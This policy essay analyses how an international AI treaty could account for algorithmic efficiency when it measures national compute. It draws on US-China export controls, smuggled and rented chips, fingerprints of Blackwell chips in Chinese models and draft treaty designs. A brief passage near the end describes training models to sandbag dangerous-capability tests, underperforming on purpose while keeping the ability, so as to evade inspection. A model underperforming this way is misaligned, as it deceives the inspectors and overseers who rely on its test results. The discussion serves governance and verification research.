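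The opposite argument is that laboratories need compute to find efficient methods, because those with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the United States and China, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as AI models take over more of the research. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the chip shortage as a chief constraint. Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls, so its selection of evidence warrants some caution. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, also told a congressional committee in April 2026 that a lack of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, though he blamed limited capital as well as the controls.

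Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations uses DeepSeek V4 as evidence that the controls work. In a comment reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, he notes that DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best models. He considers this consistent with an American lead of about seven months, and thinks the lead may be growing as American companies use AI to develop new models.

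A steady lag does not prove McGuire right, because nobody knows how large the lag would have been without the controls. He and the Brookings article could both be partly right. The controls may keep Chinese models further behind than they would otherwise be, while Chinese laboratories still do better than their recorded chips would suggest. That better performance alone would lead a compute-based treaty to understate China's capability.

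Controls can also reduce efficiency. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) notes that limited compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models soon and preparing for future sanctions. This trade-off seems to have hurt DeepSeek. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek moved its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and that a serious training failure occurred in mid-2025. A failed run uses chips and produces no model, so it lowers A for the company as a whole.

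### Smuggled and rented chips

The timing of Chinese companies' moves is good evidence that export controls pushed computing abroad, and much better than the evidence that the controls made anyone more efficient. After the 2023 revision, many Chinese companies turned to renting capacity in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. After the H20 ban, Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region.

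Smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. An earlier estimate, published by CNAS (2025), was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

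Documents that name particular chips show much smaller flows than trade statistics suggest. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It traced another $13.4 million of chips through South-east Asia between 2022 and 2025. By contrast, according to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have an incentive to keep chip names out of contracts, so a treaty inspector relying on purchase records would probably find only a tiny fraction of the smuggled chips.

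For each of several estimates, the table shows the factor by which leaving those chips out of a count would inflate China's measured efficiency. The factor is 1 / (1 − s), where s is the missing share of all Chinese compute.

| Source | Chips the count misses | Share of Chinese compute | Inflation of measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Smuggled, through 2025 | about a third | 1.5 |
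| Institute for Progress, in Hindustan Times | Rented, late 2026 | nearly a quarter | 1.3 |
| Institute for Progress, in Hindustan Times | Rented and smuggled, late 2026 | about 45% | 1.8 |
| Hutong Research, in The Straits Times | Rented, late 2026 | about 30% | 1.4 |
| ChinaTalk | Rented, November 2026 | about a fifth | 1.3 |
| ChinaTalk | Rented, counting only chips usable for frontier training | about a third | 1.5 |

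The range around Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips would give values from 1.2 to 2.3. The Hutong figure comes from The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, and the ChinaTalk figures come from its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third. The drop to a fifth comes from a new model of Chinese compute, so it does not show that Chinese companies were renting less.

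Factors of this size matter because the undercount for national stocks was small. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the chips supplied to each country since 2022 implied an undercount factor of about 1.5 for China. Chips rented abroad could account for most of that even without better algorithms, but not for the factor of 3.3 that comes from a sixteenfold gap between leading developers, because that gap already includes rented chips.

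Counting compute by location also attributes it to the wrong country when companies train models abroad. ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A treaty that based each country's obligations on the chips within its borders would give Malaysia heavier obligations because of models that Chinese companies train there.

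### The Blackwell fingerprints

Estimates of hidden chips depend on many assumptions. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, instead looked for traces of the chips in models that anyone can download. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on the chip, and training does not erase it completely. DePue searched for combinations of seed and hardware that could have produced the traces he found.

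Nvidia's Blackwell chips are the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100, H800 and H200. Some Blackwell chips have 148 processor cores and others have 152, and the two groups leave different patterns. Six models from four Chinese companies matched one group or the other. The table leaves out Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, which began from the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it.

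| Developer | Latest main model matching Hopper before the switch | Models matching Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell chips for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
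| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. DePue's search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so he expected chance alone to produce a best match of about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result lies from ordinary random variation. The strongest result for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

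The matches identify only the type of chip on which a developer created a model's starting values, and the developer could in principle have trained the model on different chips afterwards. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, although DePue excluded them for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the others. The United States also restricts the export of those AMD chips to China. The method cannot show where the chips were, how a company got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. All six models came out before the rental rule took effect, so training them on Blackwell chips rented in Malaysia might well have been legal.

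The chip numbers in the table are rougher. DePue divided each model's estimated training compute by the speed of the chips, assuming they ran at 35% of peak speed. The full ranges are much wider, with K3's running from 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The same calculation for V3 gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.

These runs are so small compared with a national stock of several million H100-equivalents that an inspector could miss all the chips they use and still have a nearly accurate count of China's chips. Hidden chips distort a measure based on chip stock, but they do not change the estimate of a single model's efficiency, since a run takes the same number of operations on a smuggled chip as on a licensed one. A measure based on training runs would go wrong only if a run itself went unreported.

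Four companies moved to faster chips within a few months of one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity had freed Chinese developers from needing the best hardware. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

### What DeepSeek trained V4 on

DeepSeek attracts the most attention because its models are the main example of Chinese efficiency. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek was training its models inside China on Nvidia chips bought before the American restrictions, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속*. US officials later alleged that it had used Blackwell chips for V4. The two accounts could both be true if they describe different work, but Nvidia has never been free to sell Blackwell chips to China, so a legal stockpile cannot explain the alleged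 use of them.

ChinaTalk's April 2026 article *DeepSeek-V4* concludes that DeepSeek still trained the model on Nvidia hardware, but adapted it to run on Chinese chips. DeepSeek used a low-precision number format that several Chinese chips can handle, and wrote much of its low-level code in a language it can translate for different hardware. The day after the release, Huawei confirmed that its Ascend systems could run the model.

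According to the Shenzhen government, a team that included Huawei and local universities used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June to post-train V4-Pro, updating all of its 1.6 trillion parameters (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). If accurate, this shows that Ascend chips can do a demanding form of training on a very large model, but it is not evidence of how DeepSeek pre-trained V4 months earlier. The evidence overall suggests that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, most likely Blackwell, and that Huawei chips run the finished model.

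DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. A competitive V5 would show that China can train a leading model without American hardware. Using Ascends could also make hidden compute easier to count, because analysts can estimate Huawei's output from its factories. If DeepSeek replaced rented or smuggled Nvidia Blackwells with Ascends of equal computing power, China's recorded compute would rise and its apparent efficiency would fall, even if DeepSeek's algorithms stayed the same.

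Huawei probably cannot make enough chips for the whole country. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that its output would be about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it doubled the number of chips it makes to four million. Memory is another bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that its South Korean competitors first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

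### Whether releases slowed when rental closed

By late November 2026, reports suggested that Chinese laboratories were already slowing down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives the most detailed account, citing unnamed sources. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source thought the rental rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas compute.

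The rental rule cannot have caused GLM-5.5's original delay, because it took effect on 19 November, when the model should have been nearly finished, and existing data centres still had three months to apply for licences. One of the sources instead blamed American companies' defences against distillation. Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of access that had not happened, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1-Pro that same month. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times its size thanks to a new design. Independent tests could confirm this as an efficiency gain under pressure, but the only evidence so far is Zhipu's own claim.

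In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan said he expects limits on distillation to affect post-training and smaller updates first, and the loss of rented chips to affect mainly the long pre-training runs behind flagship models. Tencent's president said that the company's next generation of models might take longer to develop, and two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia.

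ChinaTalk modeled the rule's effect before there were results to measure, calculating how much later China would reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, each 10% of rented compute that the rule actually blocks adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month gain in the article's title would require blocking slightly more than half of rented compute. If Chinese compute doubles every year, a six-month delay leaves China with about 30% less compute than it would otherwise have.

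It is unclear how much the rule will stop. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for an app's users, and will have to decide what qualifies. The largest Johor operator earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Chinese companies are also looking for capacity in Europe, and in the United States through local entities with no obvious link to China.

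Closing the rental route could make compute a better measure for a treaty. A count of chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in Johor. If the companies lose access to those chips and their models fall further behind, the count will stay the same, but capability will drop closer to the level the count implies. The rule also requires exporters to keep records of whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, which treaty inspectors would want to know. But if the companies rent through better-disguised intermediaries instead, the same compute will become harder to find.

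### What would show the gap widening

The simplest sign would be a growing gap in recorded compute while the capability lag stays constant. For example, if the American lead in recorded compute rose from 5-fold to 10-fold while the lag stayed at seven months and the leaders' effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, the undercount factor would double from about 1 to 2. The cause could still be smuggling, distillation or skill, so the table lists observations that would help to distinguish them.

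| Observation | What it would suggest | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded American lead grows and the lag does not | The gap between compute and capability is widening | Probably yes until mid-2026. The American share of new chips rose from about 60% to 78%, and most estimates of the lag stayed near seven months or fell |
| The same pattern after adding smuggled and rented chips | Chinese developers are getting more from each chip, or more help from American models | Unknown, because the estimates of hidden chips are too wide |
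| Chinese models need fewer operations than others released at the same time | Chinese developers have better methods | Mixed. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the general trend in efficiency |
| The lag grows after Chinese companies lose rented chips | Hidden compute explained part of the apparent efficiency | Too early. Reports of delays are mostly forecasts |

The first row is the best evidence that the gap widened under the controls, although the figures have weaknesses. A rising American share doesn't necessarily mean a falling Chinese one, because other countries' shares could have shrunk instead. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found a growing lag. The trend covers a period when Chinese companies were renting more chips abroad, so some of the widening appeared only in the records.

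If the lag grows in 2027, the cause will be hard to identify, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months that BIS closed the rental route. Comparing Chinese developers may help. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than the others, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on domestic systems. If Moonshot slows much more than rivals that are equally cut off from American models, lost compute is the likelier cause. One source expects Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027, which would make it one of the first large models to show the effect.

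## Adjusting national compute for efficiency

A treaty that ranks states by compute could correct the ranking by weighting each state's chips for how well it uses them. If state i has K units of raw compute and an efficiency factor of A, its adjusted share is:

share of state i = (K_i × A_i) / (sum of K × A over all states)

Suppose state X has 16 units of compute, state Y has 1, and state Z has 0.2. Compared with X, Y gets four times as much out of each unit and Z gets twice as much.

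| State | Raw compute | Raw share | Efficiency factor | Effective compute | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16 | 93% | 1 | 16 | 78% |
| Y | 1 | 6% | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| Z | 0.2 | 1% | 2 | 0.4 | 2% |

The correction more than triples Y's share but barely changes Z's, because Z has too few chips for a factor of 2 to matter much. X's share falls by 15 points even though its chips and methods haven't changed, so X would care a great deal about how inspectors assessed Y.

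Y's factor would only be an estimate. With a factor of 2, Y's share would be about 11%, and with a factor of 6 it would be about 27%. Estimates of China's undercount factor vary even more, from about 0.5 to 7, and applying that range to Y would give a share between 3% and 30%. If a treaty imposed heavier duties on states with more than 10%, the choice of estimate could therefore determine whether those duties applied to Y.

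A treaty could account for algorithmic efficiency in four main ways. Negotiators could lower its compute limits for all states each year, estimate an efficiency factor for each state, infer efficiency from capability lags, or use raw compute only to decide whose models inspectors should test.

### A yearly cut for every state

The easiest correction to administer is a limit on training compute that falls each year at the worldwide rate of algorithmic progress:

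limit after t years = original limit / r^t

Here r is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and it is the only number states have to agree on. A limit of 10²⁵ operations set in 2023 would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ by 2026 if r is 3, and to 10²² if r is 10.

The EU's AI Act is close to this design, though it contains no fixed rate. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and can do so without new legislation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this requirement as a statutory duty. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, adds that capability benchmarks should supplement the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific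 Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, proposes regular reviews by regulators and expert groups.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to any change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). That July, an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for many high-risk AI systems but not those for the largest general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

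In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler explain why better algorithms can justify either lowering or raising a compute threshold. Lowering it keeps it tied to the same level of capability, but also brings in start-ups and academics, who can afford more capable models than before, and gives the regulator many more developers to oversee. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself against a given model. They suspect that the EU AI Act's mention of hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ operations but don't change what a developer can achieve with them.

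They also describe a threshold that adjusts itself, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. On Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, just below GPT-5 and well above Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run on Epoch's index. This rule would exempt every Chinese model on the index, including those a few months behind the best American ones.

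A single limit also cannot suit states that differ in efficiency. X needs 2 units of compute to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and Y needs only half a unit. A limit of 2 units would let Y train that model, while a limit of half a unit would also stop X from training models that need only a quarter as much compute as the dangerous one. Lowering the limit each year at the same rate for both states would not change the fourfold difference or Y's 6% share.

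How soon falling limits become impossible to enforce depends partly on the smallest cluster that inspectors can monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper points out that if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors need to monitor shrinks 3-fold a year too. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years, or about 14 months if algorithms improved 10-fold a year.

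### A factor for each state

A separate factor for each state would distinguish Y from X. Inspectors would take the best model a state has trained and compare its training compute with what developers in a reference state would need to match it at the same date:

A = compute the reference state needs for that capability / compute the state used

If developers in the reference state, X, would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match Y's best model, and Y used 10²⁵, then Y's efficiency factor is 4. The calculation requires Y's chip count, its best model's score and training compute, and a curve relating compute to capability in X. Researchers have barely measured such curves, which is the main reason the estimate of yearly progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* was so uncertain.

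The result also depends heavily on which models inspectors compare. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B suggests a factor of 11 for China, and comparing R1 with Grok 3 suggests about 90. Amodei's comparison of V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no advantage. Errors in the training compute estimates carry over directly into the factor. If the estimate of Y's training compute could be three times too high or too low, Y's share could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

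Developers within one country also differ in efficiency. If Y had the factor that the results of Mertens and colleagues imply for DeepSeek, Qwen or 01.AI, its share would be 11%, 30% or 58%, respectively. American developers vary about as much, so X's factor would be equally hard to determine. Inspectors could weight each company's factor by its chips, but they would need to know how much compute each company used, including what it rented abroad. They would also have to assume that a company's efficiency in one training run applies to all its other work.

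In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation, partly because every performance measure it could be based on has drawbacks. A model's loss on a collection of text is easy to measure but is no better a guide to danger than raw compute. Tests of practical skills are more directly related to danger, but scores can jump suddenly and developers can game the tests. Researchers also disagree about when to measure performance, since post-training or a better prompt can raise a model's score with little extra compute.

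Heim and Koessler suggested that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute a kind of GDP per capita for AI. Epoch's capability index is now a reasonable candidate for that basket. But calculating the factor also requires training compute figures, and Epoch labels several of its estimates for leading models speculative. Heim and Koessler's advice therefore still seems right for a factor that would determine a state's legal duties.

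### Working back from the capability lag

Inspectors could avoid estimating training compute by dividing X's compute by the effective gap that Y's lag implies:

adjusted compute of Y = K_X / g^(T / 12)

If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor g of 15 each year, a lag T of six months gives Y about 4 units, and a lag of 16 months gives Z about 0.4, the same as in the first example. The formula needs only X's compute, a growth rate and the dates when models reached the same capability.

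Y's own chips do not appear in the formula. This is an advantage if Y has smuggled chips or rents them abroad, because inspectors don't have to find them. But the treaty would then rank states by the capability of their models, expressed in units of compute, rather than by the compute they have. If Y dismantled half its chips, its adjusted compute would stay the same until its models fell further behind. Y would have little reason to accept limits on its chips if cutting them did not reduce its duties. The measure would also leave out how many copies of a model Y can run, which depends on its chips.

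The growth rate is at least as hard to agree on as the rate of algorithmic progress, because it includes that rate. With a lag of six months, Y's share is 20% if g is 15 and 12% if g is 50. If g is 15, Y's share falls from 28% to 9% as the lag rises from 4 months to 10.

Shares would also jump whenever a major model came out. Kimi K2.5 cut China's lag from more than eight months to less than six in a single day. The same change would raise Y's share from 14% to 20%, and the share would then gradually fall until the next release. Averaging over a year or two would make shares steadier but slower to reflect a real advance. The method also fails for states that have never released a leading model, because they have no lag to measure.

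### Raw compute as a filter before tests

A treaty could avoid putting an exact number on efficiency by using raw compute only to decide whose models inspectors test, and then basing duties on the results. The filter would be:

test a state if K ≥ D / A_max

D is the compute that X needs to train the dangerous model, and A_max is the highest efficiency factor that any state could plausibly have. With D at 2 units and A_max at 6, the filter is D/A_max, or a third of a unit, so inspectors would test models from X and Y but not from Z. With A_max at 10, they would test Z's models too. If negotiators set A_max too high, inspectors would do some unnecessary testing, whereas in a treaty based on shares the same mistake would give a state the wrong duties.

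Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, favour this use of compute for individual models because testing every model would be expensive, although tests are much more informative about risk. Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take, except at high thresholds that affect only a few well-resourced companies. Treaty designers could appeal to that exception for the few states with very large chip stocks. The exception would not help with Y, since the reason for testing Y is its efficiency.

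According to Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Act likewise lets a developer whose model exceeds the threshold argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines a similar arrangement between states. Auditors would examine the models, information security and governance of developers above a compute threshold, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

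The filter fails if a dangerous model falls below it. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations and described a threshold of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ as very cautious, since it would catch many harmless models. DeepSeek trained R1 within that lower range months later. Heim and Koessler also suggested a safety margin of about tenfold in case developers found better ways to improve models after pre-training, though they did not expect such methods to let a model skip several generations. OpenAI previewed o1 the next month, and the gain from early reasoning models was roughly tenfold, as large as the whole margin.

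A test can show that a model has an ability, but it's hard to prove that the model lacks one, and small changes to a question can change the answer a lot. Inspectors can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone could have stolen it. The filter also misses small biological models such as AlphaFold, whose abilities, according to Heim and Koessler, depend much more on the quality of their data. It also misses a state like Z that downloads a dangerous model instead of training one.

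### What inspectors could observe

Even a plain count of operations depends on the developer's cooperation. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes the two methods in the Commission's guidelines. A developer can track its chip usage or calculate the operations from the model's design. The first method requires usage records and the second requires the number of training tokens, and many companies publish neither.

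States would also need to measure training compute the same way, and Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for doing so. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the AI Act's figure also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If Y reported only pre-training and X reported everything, Y would look more efficient than it is. The draft by Scher and colleagues settles one measurement question by counting an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not halve its reported total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

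The draft would also give inspectors better evidence on algorithms than anyone outside the companies has today. Before any run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to show them its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and they could ask for copies of the model during training and afterwards. They could then estimate efficiency by comparing the model's compute with its abilities in tests.

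Inspectors who only read the code might recognise a new way of balancing work between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model without knowing how much compute it saves. They could find out by training models with and without it, but when Gundlach and colleagues ran such tests on known methods, the researchers could explain little of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency.

Inspection could reduce the efficiency gap. If X's inspectors learn how Y trains its models and X's developers copy the methods, Y's share falls from 20% back to 6%. Heim and Koessler warn that even publishing effective compute figures could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. The draft would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but they could still remember an idea that can be explained in a sentence or two.

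The state-specific and lag-based designs also have a timing problem, because inspectors can estimate efficiency only after a model appears. DeepSeek released R1 within a month of V3, which would have made a factor calculated from V3 out of date. The state would already have the new capability, but the treaty would treat the state as less advanced until inspectors finished their next assessment.

### Reasons to look inefficient

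If a state's duties depend on its efficiency, it gains by appearing less efficient than it is. Suppose Y used 10²⁵ operations for its best model but reports 2 × 10²⁵. Its efficiency factor falls from 4 to 2, and its share from 20% to 11%. Inspectors, who would normally look for unreported compute, would have to look for reported compute that was never used.

A limit on the size of training runs would discourage states from exaggerating the size of their runs, because an exaggerated figure could exceed the limit. A treaty that used both rules would therefore give states reasons to overreport and to underreport. But these incentives would rarely balance, and a state whose runs were far below the limit could exaggerate safely.

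A state could also hide its best model, or train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks while keeping the ability. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Companies that sell models have a reason to show what those models can do, because underperforming in public would lose them customers. A military laboratory or a company with an unreleased model does not have this reason.

DeepSeek V4 is an example of how such a treaty would change incentives. In the lag formula, with g at 15, Y's share would be 38% using the two-month lag that DeepSeek's own results implied, and 14% using the eight-month lag that US government testers found. China would have reason to cite the US government's results, and the US government would have reason to cite DeepSeek's. Neither could be trusted to run the tests alone. Joint testing with private questions would help, but each side would still know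 that the other benefited from a particular result.

Under the filter design, a state would gain nothing by reporting a longer run, because its duties depend on what the model can do. It could still hide a model or make one deliberately underperform on tests, and testers would have to work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than companies do for ordinary benchmarks.

### Whether efficient states should carry heavier duties

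Under an efficiency correction, Y would take on more duties than a state with the same number of chips but worse engineers. Its government could fairly object that the treaty penalises skill, and that X had refused to sell it chips and was now punishing it for managing without them. Efficient methods also make useful applications cheaper, so a state that had spent years developing such methods might see little reason to join.

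Whether a treaty should adjust a state's compute for efficiency depends on the purpose of the duty being assigned. If inspections exist to prevent a state from training a model that helps people make pathogens, they should be based on the state's ability to train one, however it acquired that ability. A state that needs half a unit of compute to train the model, and has it, is as dangerous as one that needs 2 units and has them. Contributions to the cost of the treaty's staff should not be adjusted in this way, because efficiency at training models does not make a state richer. Raw compute or national income would be a fairer basis for them.

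Absolute limits are also easier to defend than shares. Under a share-based rule, Y's duties could rise because X had closed some data centres, even though Y had become no more dangerous. Under the filter, Y's duties would depend on whether its models pass a test of dangerous capability. The same test would apply to X and to an inefficient state with many chips.

Politics may rule out country-specific efficiency factors before anyone settles whether they are fair. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each have a veto on the governing council, so China could block a factor that raised its own share. Both countries would more easily accept a common rule without country-specific estimates.

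### Whether distilled capability should count

If Y's factor of 4 comes entirely from distilling X's models, Y's share is 20% with distillation counted and 6% without it. The 20% figure is better for judging what Y can do today, and the 6% figure is better for predicting what it could train without access to X's models. Most states would owe only part of their factor to distillation, and inspectors would have no reliable way to tell how much.

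Adding the teacher model's compute to the student's would be one way to reflect the capability a student gains from its teacher, but the result depends heavily on which part of the teacher's compute counts. One option is to add only the operations used to generate the training data, which the AI Act includes in its total. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. R1 would therefore have needed about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to write the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for distillation, not counting discarded answers. Training the largest student on those tokens took at most 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, so including the operations used to generate them adds about 6%. R1's own training took around 700 times as many operations as that student's distillation. Including R1's training would make the student look like a frontier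 project, and the same operations would be counted again for every other model that learned from R1.

The limits in the MIRI draft would barely restrict distillation. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement, reasoning that governments can't stop people from using the many powerful models already released but can stop large modifications to them. Distilling R1 into the 70-billion-parameter model took about a twentieth of that limit, which is also below the 10²² operations at which the draft would require approval. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do it in about four days. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 would have been closer to the limit. It took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran as fast as they did for V3, but they probably ran slower, so the training might have been narrowly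 legal.

### Limiting research as well as compute

Treaty proposals have mostly kept raw operations as their unit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI development above an agreed amount of compute. Barnett's 2026 analysis of an international agreement also keeps a raw threshold and relies on lowering it. Neither of these, nor the MIRI draft, uses effective compute to set limits or divide duties between states.

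The MIRI draft would instead cap compute (C) and try to stop efficiency (A) from growing. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow only approved methods in runs above 10²². It would also prohibit research that greatly reduces the compute needed for advanced general-purpose AI, and restrict research on better AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

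Scher and colleagues give two reasons for restricting research besides the shrinking clusters. A sudden advance could undermine the limits with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might also need far less compute than today's.

Scher and colleagues set the training limit low, at 10²⁴ operations, partly to allow for progress before the treaty takes effect. The limit would have prohibited both V3 and R1. But if algorithms became 3 times as efficient in the year after the draft appeared, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations did when the draft was written. If they became 10 times as efficient, it would match a run of 10²⁵.

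Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep an outdated threshold in place. The technical body would also test models from permitted runs to see whether algorithms were improving despite the ban.

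Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring people more than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. They propose interviews with researchers, checks on where former AI researchers work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because eight H100s sufficed for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study, and the draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

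A secret discovery would matter more under the ban than it does now. If Y quadrupled its A while every other state's stayed constant, X could not respond by copying the method or scaling up its training. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being detected.
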